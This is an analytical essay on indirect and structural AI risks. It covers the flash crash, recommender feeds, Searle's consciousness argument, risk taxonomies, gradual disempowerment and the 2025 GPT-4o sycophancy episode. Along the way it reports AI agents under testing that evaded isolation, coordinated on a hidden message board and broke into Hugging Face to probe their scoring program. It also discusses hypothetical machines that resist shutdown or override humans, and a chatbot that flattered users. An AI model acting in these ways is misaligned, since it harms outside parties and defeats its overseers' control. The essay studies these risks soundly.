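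At 2:45:28 the exchange's safety system stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. That was enough for some buyers to come back, and the price began to recover.

Individual shares kept falling, partly because of other safety measures. Many trading firms had set their programs to stop if prices moved too far, so that somebody could check what was going on. This was sensible for each firm, but when many stopped together, hardly anyone was left to buy. Some orders were then matched with placeholder offers that nobody had expected to use, and shares changed hands for a penny or for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. Trades closer to the earlier prices stood, including automatic sales at half price.

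In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied the records of every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before. They identified 16 accounts as high-frequency traders and compared, second by second, how their holdings changed with the price. The pattern did not change during the crash. Together, these traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts during the four days, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500. But in the thirteen minutes before the trading pause, long-term investors tried to sell about 30,000 more contracts than other long-term investors wanted to buy. The high-frequency traders, trading as usual, could not absorb nearly that many.

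They may still have made the crash worse. An earlier version of the paper, *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues, 2011), concluded that they had not triggered the crash but had exacerbated it. The later version is more cautious about this. The two findings are compatible, because a trading habit that does no harm on a normal day can do harm when everyone is selling.

Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that some people in the market doubted that the mutual fund's sale caused the crash at all. The official figures give them some support, since the fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause, less than half of the 80,000 that long-term sellers sold in total. Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reported that bogus trades by Navinder Singh Sarao, whom police in London arrested in 2015, also "may have contributed"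 to the sell-off. But none of these explanations requires any of the programs to have intended harm.

The market was tightly coupled, in Perrow's sense, and regulators partly knew it. They had set up a joint committee before the crash because the share and futures markets were becoming closely connected. But each firm had designed its own automatic pause, and apparently nobody was responsible for working out what would happen if all the firms paused at once.

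Two years later, the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes, according to *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. That was a direct hazard, because the firm's own code was defective and the firm bore the loss. In the flash crash, most of the programs roughly followed their owners' instructions, and much of the harm came from how the programs affected one another.

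### Feeds that may change their readers

A recommender system is a program that chooses which posts, videos or articles to show each person. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued in *Human Compatible* (2019) that a system built to maximise clicks can get more of them either by learning what people like or by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict. Russell thought people with extreme political views were more predictable, so such a system might push its users towards extremes even though nobody had programmed it to and it had no understanding of politics.

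Suppose a system shows someone 100 articles a day and she clicks on ten. If it switches to more extreme articles, she clicks on only six a day at first, but after thirty days her tastes have changed and she clicks on fifteen. The system loses 120 clicks in the first month, then gains five a day and makes up the loss after another 24 days. A system that maximises clicks over one month would therefore keep showing her the original articles, while one that maximises them over a year would change her tastes and gain about 1,550 clicks.

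Russell's argument therefore depends a lot on how far into the future the system's score measures results, and many recommender systems mostly learn to predict what a person will do next. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Micah Carroll, Russell and colleagues, 2022) found that systems trained for long-term engagement shifted the preferences of simulated users, but the researchers had written the rules for how those users could change. A system trained only on short-term results might still change people by accident, if angry posts get the most clicks today and readers gradually become angrier.

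Experiments on social media users have found much smaller effects than public discussion of algorithms might suggest. For three months around the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed that showed the newest posts first. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) reported in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* that these users spent much less time on both platforms but showed no significant change in polarisation. In a related experiment with about 23,000 Facebook users, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) reduced posts from politically like-minded sources by about a third and also found no measurable effect on polarisation.

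These are good experiments, and they count against the idea that changing a feed soon makes people more moderate. They are weaker evidence that the feed had never changed anybody, because most participants had already used it for years. Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues (2024) also pointed out that Meta had temporarily altered its ordinary algorithm around the election, which reduced the amount of untrustworthy news it showed. So the comparison group was not using quite the algorithm people were worried about.

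A later experiment on X, formerly Twitter, suggests that starting to use a feed algorithm can change people's opinions even if stopping does not. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Germain Gauthier and colleagues (2026) assigned nearly 5,000 American users to either the algorithm or a newest-first feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the algorithm became more conservative on some political questions, but those who switched away from it did not move back. One likely reason is that the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they kept seeing after the switch. The Meta researchers had only tested switching the algorithm off, so they could have missed an effect of switching it on.

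Neither switch on X significantly changed how much people disliked the other party. But Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, found that changing the order of posts could. During the 2024 election campaign, they used a browser extension to move hostile political posts up or down the X feeds of about 1,250 people. After ten days, people who saw more of these posts felt about two points colder towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw fewer felt about two points warmer.

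Together these experiments show that a feed can change people's politics a little, at least on X. They do not show that any system changed its users in order to make them more predictable, which is the most worrying part of Russell's argument. They also compare one user with another, so they miss anything that affects everybody, such as politicians learning to write angrier posts because the algorithm favours them. (Chatbots that flatter people because people reward flattery raise much the same worry.)

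### Searle's argument

Russell's argument applies only to a system that selects its actions by their results, but the system doesn't have to enjoy getting clicks. Searle thought the difference between selecting actions this way and enjoying the results was crucial.

In 1980 Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a book of rules for answering questions written in Chinese. The man follows the rules so well that people outside think he understands the language, but he understands none of it. Searle concluded that a computer does not understand anything merely by running a program. He later applied this argument to *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book warning about machines that far surpass human intelligence.

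Searle argued that a computer has no consciousness, and that a thing without consciousness has no real beliefs, desires or motives. He concluded that a superintelligent computer could not decide to destroy us for reasons of its own, and that this prospect "is not a real danger". He accepted that people could program robots to kill. He also accepted that a computer without consciousness could fly a plane, drive a car or win at chess, because those tasks require only appropriate behaviour.

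He used "consciousness" to mean what philosophers call phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience, or what it feels like to be in some state. Behaviour is goal-directed if we predict it best by assuming that a system has a target and acts to reach it, whether or not the system feels anything.

One can accept everything Searle believed about consciousness and still reject his conclusion, because a machine with no feelings, and therefore no malice, can kill people.

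### A missile, a car and a chess program

The Future of Life Institute's *The Top Myths About Advanced AI* gives the well-known example of a heat-seeking missile. The missile has a goal in the sense that the simplest explanation of its movements is that it is trying to hit something, and a person it was chasing would not feel safer for knowing that machines can't really have goals.

The missile is a good counterexample to the view that only conscious things can pursue a target, but not quite to Searle's view. He explicitly allowed for machines that people program to kill, but denied that a machine could set out to kill on its own. Engineers gave the missile its target-seeking behaviour, and a person fired it.

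Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, argues that the danger of AI lies in its behaviour, so its consciousness is irrelevant. He mentions self-driving cars as machines that can obviously hurt people. That seems right, but Searle could agree that a self-driving car might run someone over. Hibbard also objects to Searle's remark that behaviour is irrelevant if the inner processes are wrong, but Searle was discussing how to build an artificial brain, not what makes a machine dangerous.

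In *Does the 'Chinese room' argument preclude a robot uprising?*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström starts from Searle's admission that a program on a silicon chip might in principle duplicate all the outward behaviour of a human brain. Suppose somebody makes such a copy of a particular woman, and Searle is right that it has no real desires. The copy must still contain something that does the same job as her desires, or it would behave differently. Häggström calls these substitutes z-desires, after the zombies in philosophy that act like people but feel nothing. The woman could form a desire to wipe out humanity, so her copy could form a z-desire to do it, with the same results.

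Häggström's other example is a chess program that adjusts how it scores positions by playing huge numbers of games against itself. It may end up giving a high score to positions with both rooks on the c-file combined with certain pawn arrangements, and will then tend to move its rooks there, though nobody told it to. In Häggström's terms, it has formed a z-desire, which affects the opponent in the same way a real desire would.

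Bostrom's argument doesn't require a machine to act entirely on its own, and the chess program didn't, since its programmers told it to win. In his best-known example, people instruct a machine to make paperclips. The machine calculates that humans might stop it, so removing them becomes an intermediate goal, much as moving the rooks does in chess. MIRI points out that Bostrom makes no assumption in his book about whether a superintelligent machine would have experiences or real intentions, which Searle failed to mention in his review.

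Russell explained the general problem in a reply that MIRI quotes. When a system's score depends on only some features of the world, the system will often push the others to extreme values if doing so raises the score at all. For example, a program that maximises a factory's output will drain a nearby river if each extra litre of water cools the machines slightly and the score omits the river. The mutual fund's selling program had a milder version of this defect, because its target included volume but not price.

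These replies refute Searle's claim about danger but do not challenge his view of consciousness. He could not consistently defend the claim about danger by arguing that a machine without consciousness would never be capable enough to threaten us, because he had already granted that such a machine might do everything a human brain does, as far as an outside observer could tell.

### Two separate scales

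The neuroscientist Rufin VanRullen made the argument more systematic in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk* (2025, revised May 2026). He treats intelligence and consciousness as two separate scales, and defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. He argues that the risk of human extinction rises with intelligence, but that consciousness does not directly add to that risk.

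VanRullen asks us to imagine using a magic wand to make a present-day AI system conscious without changing its intelligence. The result would be a conscious being about as clever as a cockroach or perhaps a mouse, and it is hard to see how that would end the world. He admits that the comparison understates the intelligence of mice. It also makes his argument look easier than it is, since readers may agree only because they aren't afraid of cockroaches. He cites a better version from Russell, in which someone analyses a program and correctly predicts that it will destroy the human race. If she then learns that the program will also be conscious when it runs, she has no reason to change her prediction.

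We can write this as a statement about probabilities. Let C be what a system can do, G the goals it acts on, and K whether it is conscious. Then

P(harm | C, G, K) = P(harm | C, G)

Learning whether a system is conscious doesn't help us predict the harm it is likely to do if we already know its abilities and goals. When we don't know them, its consciousness might be a clue to them, as in both of VanRullen's exceptions.

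The first exception is that consciousness might improve a machine's goals. Sharing another's feelings requires having experiences, so a conscious machine might feel empathy and be less willing to hurt us. VanRullen mentions at least two companies that want to develop artificial consciousness partly for this reason. He calls this outcome conceivable but not certain, and notes that humans built nuclear weapons despite being conscious and having empathy.

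The other exception is that some abilities, such as forming new concepts or general reasoning, might be impossible without consciousness. Companies that wanted those abilities would then have to build conscious machines, perhaps without realising it. Suppose that 30 out of 100 AI systems were conscious, and that the only 20 dangerous systems were all among them. Two-thirds of the conscious systems would be dangerous and none of the others would be, even though the danger came from their abilities and not from consciousness itself.

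VanRullen also mentions that people might mistreat a conscious machine without knowing it could suffer, and that the machine might turn against them as a result. Here too, the danger would come from a change in the machine's goals.

All three possibilities are hard to investigate because nobody can reliably tell whether a machine is conscious. VanRullen believes current systems are not, since they learn language mostly from other language instead of connecting words to things they have seen and handled. He says this view rests on reasonable but unproven assumptions, but his main conclusion does not depend on it. He recommends that people who work on preventing extinction focus on what systems can do and whether their goals match ours.

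### A machine that knows it feels nothing

Searle thought machines would be harmless because they had no consciousness. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (Hoel, 2026) argues more carefully that a machine would be less dangerous if it had good reason to believe it was not conscious.

Erik Hoel proposes building AI systems that could count as conscious under as few theories of consciousness as possible. His extreme example is a lookup table, which stores an answer to every possible question and only retrieves the right one. He argues that a system that knew it was not conscious would have no selfish moral reason to resist being shut down or changed. It could not appeal to its own suffering or claim that justice required giving it more power.

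Hoel's most interesting example is a well-intentioned AI system that believes it should produce as much welfare as possible, and also believes that it and its copies are conscious. If there are enough copies, or if their experiences are intense enough, it might conclude that their welfare outweighs that of all humans. It could then decide to get rid of us while still holding the values its makers gave it. Hoel would prevent this by making sure the system knew that its own welfare counted for nothing.

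This is compatible with VanRullen's argument, because a belief about consciousness is not the same as consciousness. A belief can affect what a system does, so it can affect the risk. But for the same reason, a false belief could have the same effect as a true one. Hoel's insistence on good evidence matters mainly because a very intelligent system might eventually notice that a belief was unjustified and drop it. (It also matters for the machine's sake, if it turned out to be conscious after all.)

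Hoel's argument applies to systems that decide what to do by thinking about morality. It is much less relevant to Bostrom's paperclip machine, which resists shutdown because it can't make paperclips when it is off. That machine could be certain that it felt nothing and still behave the same way. Hoel acknowledges that a non-conscious system might resist shutdown for unselfish reasons, and that misuse and undetected deception would remain dangers. He also expects such a system to be less likely to deceive people or cheat to get a high score, because he thinks knowing whose welfare counts makes its goals clearer. This is harder to believe, since a system can cheat on a test without any opinion about its own moral status.

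His proposal would remove one possible motive for harm, so how much it would help depends on how common that motive is. Even his lookup table could be dangerous if it were large enough to give intelligent answers and somebody connected it to the internet.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, two months after VanRullen revised his paper, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, without a person approving each step. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that the attackers were probably agents it had been testing for hacking ability.

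METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published a brief independent investigation in August. It found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

METR found that most of the attack seemed to be aimed at understanding how the program that scored the agents worked, rather than at stealing the answers to their test. This conclusion is somewhat uncertain, because an agent's written reasons may not fully explain its behaviour. But METR could investigate the agents' aims without first deciding whether they were conscious, just as one can work out what a chess program is attacking. Someone who wants to prevent another break-in needs to know those aims, and would learn very little from finding out whether the agents had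 felt curious.

People had set these agents to work on hacking, so Searle could say that they had not started entirely by themselves, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. They were more like Häggström's chess program, which received one goal from its makers and found others while pursuing it. The incident also makes it harder to compare present-day AI with a cockroach, but that strengthens VanRullen's main point, because the agents' abilities made them dangerous.

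The test was a precaution, because companies test a system's hacking ability to find out how dangerous it is before they release it. But it created a new hazard for a company that was not taking part, much as the bomber patrol over Thule could have started the war it was there to help prevent. An assessor who studied one agent in isolation would have missed the message board, just as a test of one trading program would have missed the flash crash.

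The general hazard was known by 2014, when Hibbard warned about machines that interfere with the source of approval for their actions. A system would have to try to understand a scoring program before it could deliberately interfere with it, but trying to understand the program is not itself interference. OpenAI had also tried to keep the agents apart, so it saw some need for containment. Deciding whether OpenAI discounted the danger or took it seriously and made a mistake would require knowing what its staff expected before the test began.

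## Indirect harm in AI risk research, 2019 to 2026

Investigators could trace the break-in at Hugging Face to particular agents and to the company running them. Structural risks may have no culprit, because they can arise even when every system works and everyone acts sensibly given what everyone else is doing.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

In the late 2010s, writers on AI policy usually divided its risks into misuse, such as faking a video to sway an election, and accidents, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm. A government that thinks this way will punish the person who faked the video or have the car fixed, and may never ask what made the harm likely.

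Zwetsloot and Dafoe's main example is the First World War. According to one account of its origins, which historians still dispute, Europe's railway timetables were so tightly interlocked that a country had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all, which left little time for diplomacy in a crisis. The trains worked as intended and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare such cases to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set it off.

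AI could have a similar effect on nuclear weapons. A country deters attack partly by keeping some of its weapons, such as those on submarines, safe from a first strike. If AI made submarines much easier to find, a government might use its weapons in a crisis for fear of losing them. AI would then have made war more likely, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered this as an illustration and did not claim to know how plausible it was.

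Incentives can also make AI itself more dangerous. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. The car's vision system, which commentators blamed, had detected her early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash, according to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit. Federal investigators later found other causes too: the software did not allow for pedestrians outside crosswalks, the safety driver was looking at her phone, and the company had a poor safety culture. Like most disasters, this one involved a mix of error, negligence and incentives, so "structural" better describes a kind of cause than a separate kind of event.

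The clearest structural cases are those in which changing one party's behaviour would hardly reduce the risk. Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, said that America would build fully autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and their speed put it at a disadvantage. Suppose that two countries both feel like this. Each values the outcome at 4 if neither builds the weapons, 3 if it alone builds them, 2 if both do, and 1 if only the other does. A country that sees a probability q of the other building them can expect

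holding back: 4(1 − q) + q = 4 − 3q

building: 3(1 − q) + 2q = 3 − q

Building is better whenever q is above one half. Two countries that would both prefer a world without these weapons may therefore both build them because each expects the other to. A treaty helps if it lets each side check on the other, since that lowers q. Zwetsloot and Dafoe likewise recommend collective solutions, and cite the Montreal Protocol as a successful example.

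Some secondary hazards are not structural. The bilharzia outbreak after the Diama Dam closed was a secondary harm, but the dam's planners could have prevented much of it on their own.

Calling a risk "structural" can also obscure responsibility. In a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah observed that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. A company that helped increase the risk might benefit from that suggestion.

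### What Google DeepMind left out

Shah later became the first author of Google DeepMind's plan for preventing advanced AI from doing severe harm to humanity. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, sort the risks into four areas:

- Misuse: a user tells an AI system to do harm, against the developer's wishes.
- Misalignment: the system knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend.
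- Mistakes: the system does harm without realising it, for example by overloading a power line that it did not know needed maintenance.
- Structural risks: harm comes from the way people, organisations or AI systems interact, and changing one person or one system would not have prevented it.

The plan covers only misuse and misalignment. Shah and colleagues left out structural risks, which they call "a much bigger category", because each may need its own solution, often a new norm or institution that an AI developer would find hard to bring about. They also left out mistakes, because they think ordinary testing should work well against them. They add that some of their technical work will still help with structural risks. For instance, if developers learn to train a system towards any target they choose, governments will be able to regulate the choice of target.

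Co-author Allan Dafoe had helped to introduce the idea of structural risk six years earlier, so the company knew of it. The reasons are also fair for limiting a technical plan. Better training methods will not end an arms race, and a plan that tried to cover everything would probably have been vague.

But these reasons concern who can act, not how much harm each kind of risk might do. Someone who read the plan as a list of what matters most would be like the mechanics who saw a fault tree with half its branches missing. Google DeepMind is also part of the structure. Shah and colleagues warn that competition could cause a "race to the bottom on safety", and their employer is one of the competitors. It cannot stop such a race alone, but it has more influence than most organisations.

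### Two meanings of "systemic"

More than 100 experts, some nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, gave guidance on the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). The report divides the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It defines systemic risks as those that result from widespread deployment of highly capable systems across society and the economy.

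The systemic category overlaps with Google DeepMind's structural risks, but it depends on how widely people use AI, not on whether one party could have prevented the harm. If millions of people get worse at writing because a chatbot does it for them, the harm is systemic. It may not be structural, since each of them could avoid it by writing without the chatbot.

The 2026 edition covers two systemic risks, one to jobs and wages and the other to people's ability to think and choose for themselves. They take up 12 of the 51 pages on particular risks, compared with 26 for malicious use and 13 for malfunctions. Page counts are a crude measure, but a subject given about a quarter of the space is hardly neglected. The 2025 edition also covered bias, privacy, copyright and damage to the environment. Bengio and colleagues dropped these to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems, where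 they thought the uncertainty was greatest, and left the broader effects to others, including a United Nations panel.

The EU's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, to mean a risk of large-scale harm from a general-purpose model, even if the harm is direct. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) lists the four systemic risks in the EU's code of practice for AI companies: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A company could therefore assess all four without considering how its products affect jobs.

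### Counting what gets attention

Developers who publish an AI model often attach a "model card", a document that describes what the model does and how it might fail. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) collected the 461,181 cards on Hugging Face in July 2024. Only 64,116 had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections contained no real information, usually because the developer had left the template blank. The rest mentioned 37,401 risks, many of them copied from other cards.

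Rao and colleagues used an AI model to sort these mentions into seven categories. They compared them with 967 risks that researchers had described, collected in the MIT Risk Repository, and with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database, which is based on news reports. Four of the categories show how much the sources differ:

| Category | Developers' model cards | Researchers' lists | Recorded incidents |
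|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Developers mostly wrote about bias and toxic output (44%) and technical failures (37%). The harms in the last two rows of the table are the closest to indirect harm. Developers mentioned these harms less often than they appeared in the incident records, and researchers mentioned them several times more often.

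Incident records cannot show that researchers exaggerate indirect harm, because a harm is recorded only if it has a date, a victim and a reporter. A similar database in 1925 would have included the deaths at the Bayway refinery but not the lead in children's teeth. Rao and colleagues point out that systemic harms take longer to appear, are harder to trace and are less likely to make the news.

The developers' figures also need careful interpretation. A model card describes one model, and one model may have little effect on employment, just as one pump barely lowers an aquifer. A card can reasonably leave out unemployment if someone else is considering all the models together. The researchers' lists have the opposite bias, because people who list risks usually try to put something under every heading.

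News coverage gives a different picture. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, gathered English-language articles about AI that national news outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. They found 16,312 articles that reported at least one negative effect, and used an AI model to sort the effects:

| Type of risk | Share of articles |
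|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as overreliance | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

An article could count under more than one heading. The "societal" category is broad and includes faked election videos, which are a fairly direct form of misuse. But economic risks, including job losses, appeared in about 25% of the articles, more than three times as many as existential risks did, so journalists were evidently covering at least one kind of indirect harm.

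Unfortunately, the study does not show how often newspapers wrote about risks to do with structure and power. Allaham and colleagues defined a category for these risks, but the AI model was poor at recognising them, so they left that category and five others out of their results.

### A gradual loss of influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the most ambitious argument about indirect harm from AI: that AI could lead to catastrophe without any system disobeying its instructions. The paper first gives two reasons why economies, cultures and governments serve people far better than they might, though imperfectly. One is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The other is that all three need people to keep them going. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is more important and easier to overlook, since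 nobody has ever seen a society that could run without people.

Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. Someone can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want to earn money, and she can pay for it because somebody wants her work. If AI does most work more cheaply, firms that keep their staff will lose business to firms that replace them. As wages shrink, companies have less reason to make what people want. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people to do others, but Kulveit and colleagues think AI might take over nearly all mental work. Expecting this could itself speed the change, because a student who thinks AI will soon do accounting has little reason to train as an accountant.

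They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment, and an example shows how the first could lead to the second. Suppose that people receive all of an economy's income today. The economy then grows tenfold, mostly through AI systems trading with one another, while people's income only doubles. People are twice as rich but relatively disempowered, because they now receive a fifth of all income and have much less say in what the economy produces. The supply of land, however, can't grow tenfold. If the price of land rises in line with total income, people can afford only a fifth as much land as before. If the prices of food and energy rose in the same way, people could go hungry even as the economy grew, which would be absolute disempowerment.

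Culture has depended on people in a similar way. A harmful ideology can spread for a while, but one that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss material could keep such ideologies going without healthy human followers. Kulveit and colleagues see an early hint of this in "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in 2023. People wrote about Sydney online, their writing became training data for later models, and some other companies' models can now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting, though the harm has been small.

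Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A state that taxed AI companies and automated its police would need its citizens much less. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to those that live on oil revenue, which can give less weight to what the public wants.

Norway is an obvious exception, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Retired people are also a difficulty for the argument, because they do little paid work but politicians court them for their votes. Both examples suggest that deliberate control can survive without much economic usefulness. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that pensioners live among workers and officials who expect to grow old themselves, and that Norway still needs Norwegians to run it. There has not yet been a country where hardly anyone's work is needed.

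Kulveit and colleagues argue that using a healthy government to rescue an unhealthy economy, for example by taxing AI and paying everyone an income, would make people depend on a government that no longer depended on them. Companies that had grown rich from AI could also use their money to influence the government, as tobacco companies did.

The argument relies heavily on AI replacing nearly all human work, not just much of it. If people remained essential for even a tenth of tasks, they would keep some bargaining power, and their wages might rise. But current wages would be a poor guide to whether this will last. Kulveit and colleagues include a simplified model in which wages grow as automation begins, then collapse before it is complete.

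### Harms that add up

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) summarises and then criticises an idea from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. She contrasts a "decisive" AI catastrophe, which is sudden and overwhelming, with an accumulative one, in which many less severe harms gradually weaken society until it collapses. In her "perfect storm" scenario, these harms are manipulation, threats to security, surveillance and the loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights.

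Harms can add up even if none is worse than what society has survived before. Suppose a country starts with 100 points of resilience, loses 10 in each crisis, and recovers 2 a year. If crises come every six years, it recovers fully each time. If AI makes them come every four years, it recovers only 8 points between crises and starts each one 2 points lower than the last. After 25 crises, or a century, it has lost half its resilience. An assessor who studied the crises one at a time would find nothing unusual about any of them. Real institutions are not this regular, and a country might learn from one crisis to handle the next one better.

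Kasirzadeh's scenario ends with institutions breaking down. In Kulveit and colleagues' scenario, institutions might run very smoothly but no longer serve people, which could be harder to notice.

### The missing opposition

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, published his critique in August 2026. He objects that both scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The scenarios include many ways one harm makes another worse, but none in which a harm provokes people to stop it. He thinks this treats technology as a force that acts on society by itself, when people have always argued over inventions, organised against some and changed how others developed.

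Jedlička wants such scenarios to include social mechanisms, by which he means recurring processes that shape how people adopt a technology and what follows. One is that people act on what they believe about a situation, whether or not it is true. If enough customers think a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail. Similarly, the expectation of very powerful AI might cause upheaval before anyone has built it, which Jedlička calls a "social singularity".

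His objection weakens the claim that present trends lead towards disempowerment. Merton's self-defeating prediction is a good example of what the claim leaves out, because a widely believed warning that workers will become powerless might help them to organise while they still have power. But the objection does not make the future look any safer. He expects conflict, reversals and sudden breaks instead of the smooth decline in the gradual scenarios, and conflict could itself do a great deal of harm.

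The critique is somewhat unfair to Kulveit and colleagues. They ask why people would not notice what was happening and work together to stop it, and they consider whether governments, markets and culture could keep each other in check. They answer that the same incentives would affect everyone who might resist, so those who held out would lose ground to those who gave in. They support this with cases in which one part of society corrupted another. Jedlička is right that opposition has also succeeded in many cases, and an argument that something is likely needs to consider both kinds of case.

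Much of this disagreement is about timing. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers, so people would have to organise before AI replaced them. A response as slow as the one to leaded petrol might be in time if AI took a century to replace most work, but not if it took twenty years.

### Who looks for indirect harm

Chin writes that second-order effects of AI, such as mass unemployment leading to political instability, are "often neglected", but not everyone neglects them. Newspapers often report economic harm, researchers list it, and governments have an international report that devotes about a quarter of its pages on particular risks to systemic risks. Kasirzadeh and two of the people who wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* contributed to that report.

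It describes AI companies much more accurately. According to Chin, the leading ones typically test their models for help with weapons, help with cyberattacks, and abilities that might lead to a sudden loss of control. A company can test one model for all of these before releasing it, but no such test could show what happens when a billion people use the model, or when every firm in an industry adopts it at once. Companies also have records of how people use their products, which outside researchers mostly lack.

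Whether indirect harms get too little attention overall is harder to judge, because the right amount depends on how large the harms will be. Nobody knows that, and counting pages or articles will not reveal it. The evidence does show that the hazard is known, and that the organisations best placed to study it regard much of it as somebody else's job. They are partly right, since no company can negotiate a treaty or redesign a tax system, but a company can still report what it knows about problems it cannot solve.

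Indirect harm is also hard to measure partly because researchers have not tried to collect some of the data. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of national income that goes to workers, the share that AI systems produce, and the proportion of major business decisions that AI mainly makes. Economists have long measured the first, but the other two would need new surveys. Bengio and colleagues report that even basic figures on which occupations use AI are scarce, particularly outside the United States, so most studies of its effect on jobs rely on estimates of which work AI could do. Researchers who studied African dams also lacked basic data.

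## Second-order harms recorded since AI assistants spread, 2023 to 2026

Companies and hospitals collect data for other reasons that can also reveal indirect harms from AI assistants. A chatbot company counts how many users like an answer, and a clinic counts how often its doctors find a polyp. Since 2023 such records have revealed four of these harms, or possible harms: a chatbot flattered people, doctors may have lost some skill, programmers can't keep up with the code they are supposed to check, and young people may be finding it harder to get hired. None of these harms required an AI system to break into anything, as the agents did at Hugging Face.

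### A chatbot that agreed too much

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it four days later. This was largely a secondary hazard, because flattery does most of its harm when people act on it.

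OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company tested the model before releasing it. Staff ran automated tests of its maths, coding and conversation, experts spent time talking to it, and a small number of users tried it. The safety tests that could block a release were "mostly focused on direct harms performed by a malicious user". None of the release tests measured sycophancy. Some experts said the model felt slightly off, but the users who tried it seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it.

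OpenAI trains a model by scoring its answers and making high-scoring answers more likely. This update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the score. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main scoring signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Suppose that the main signal gives a candid answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users give them 4 and 9. If users' ratings make up a share w of the total, the scores are

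candid: 8(1 − w) + 4w = 8 − 4w

flattering: 6(1 − w) + 9w = 6 + 3w

The flattering answer scores higher once w is above 2/7, or about 29%. A small change in the weights can reverse what the model learns, even though the main signal still gives candour the higher score. Asking a few users whether they liked the finished model was unlikely to reveal this, because the model had been learning to get their approval.

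Users quickly noticed the problem, and The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) covered their complaints. OpenAI's staff were also watching the feedback and could see by the Sunday after the release that something was wrong. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company first explained that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

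OpenAI had discounted a known hazard. It had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and had researchers studying emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The testers' warning was vague, though, and overruling it probably looked more reasonable in April than it does now.

The model's behaviour clearly changed, but there is much less evidence that the change hurt people. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which someone pretended to have an eating disorder and ChatGPT encouraged it. This shows what the model would do, but not that anyone's illness got worse during those few days.

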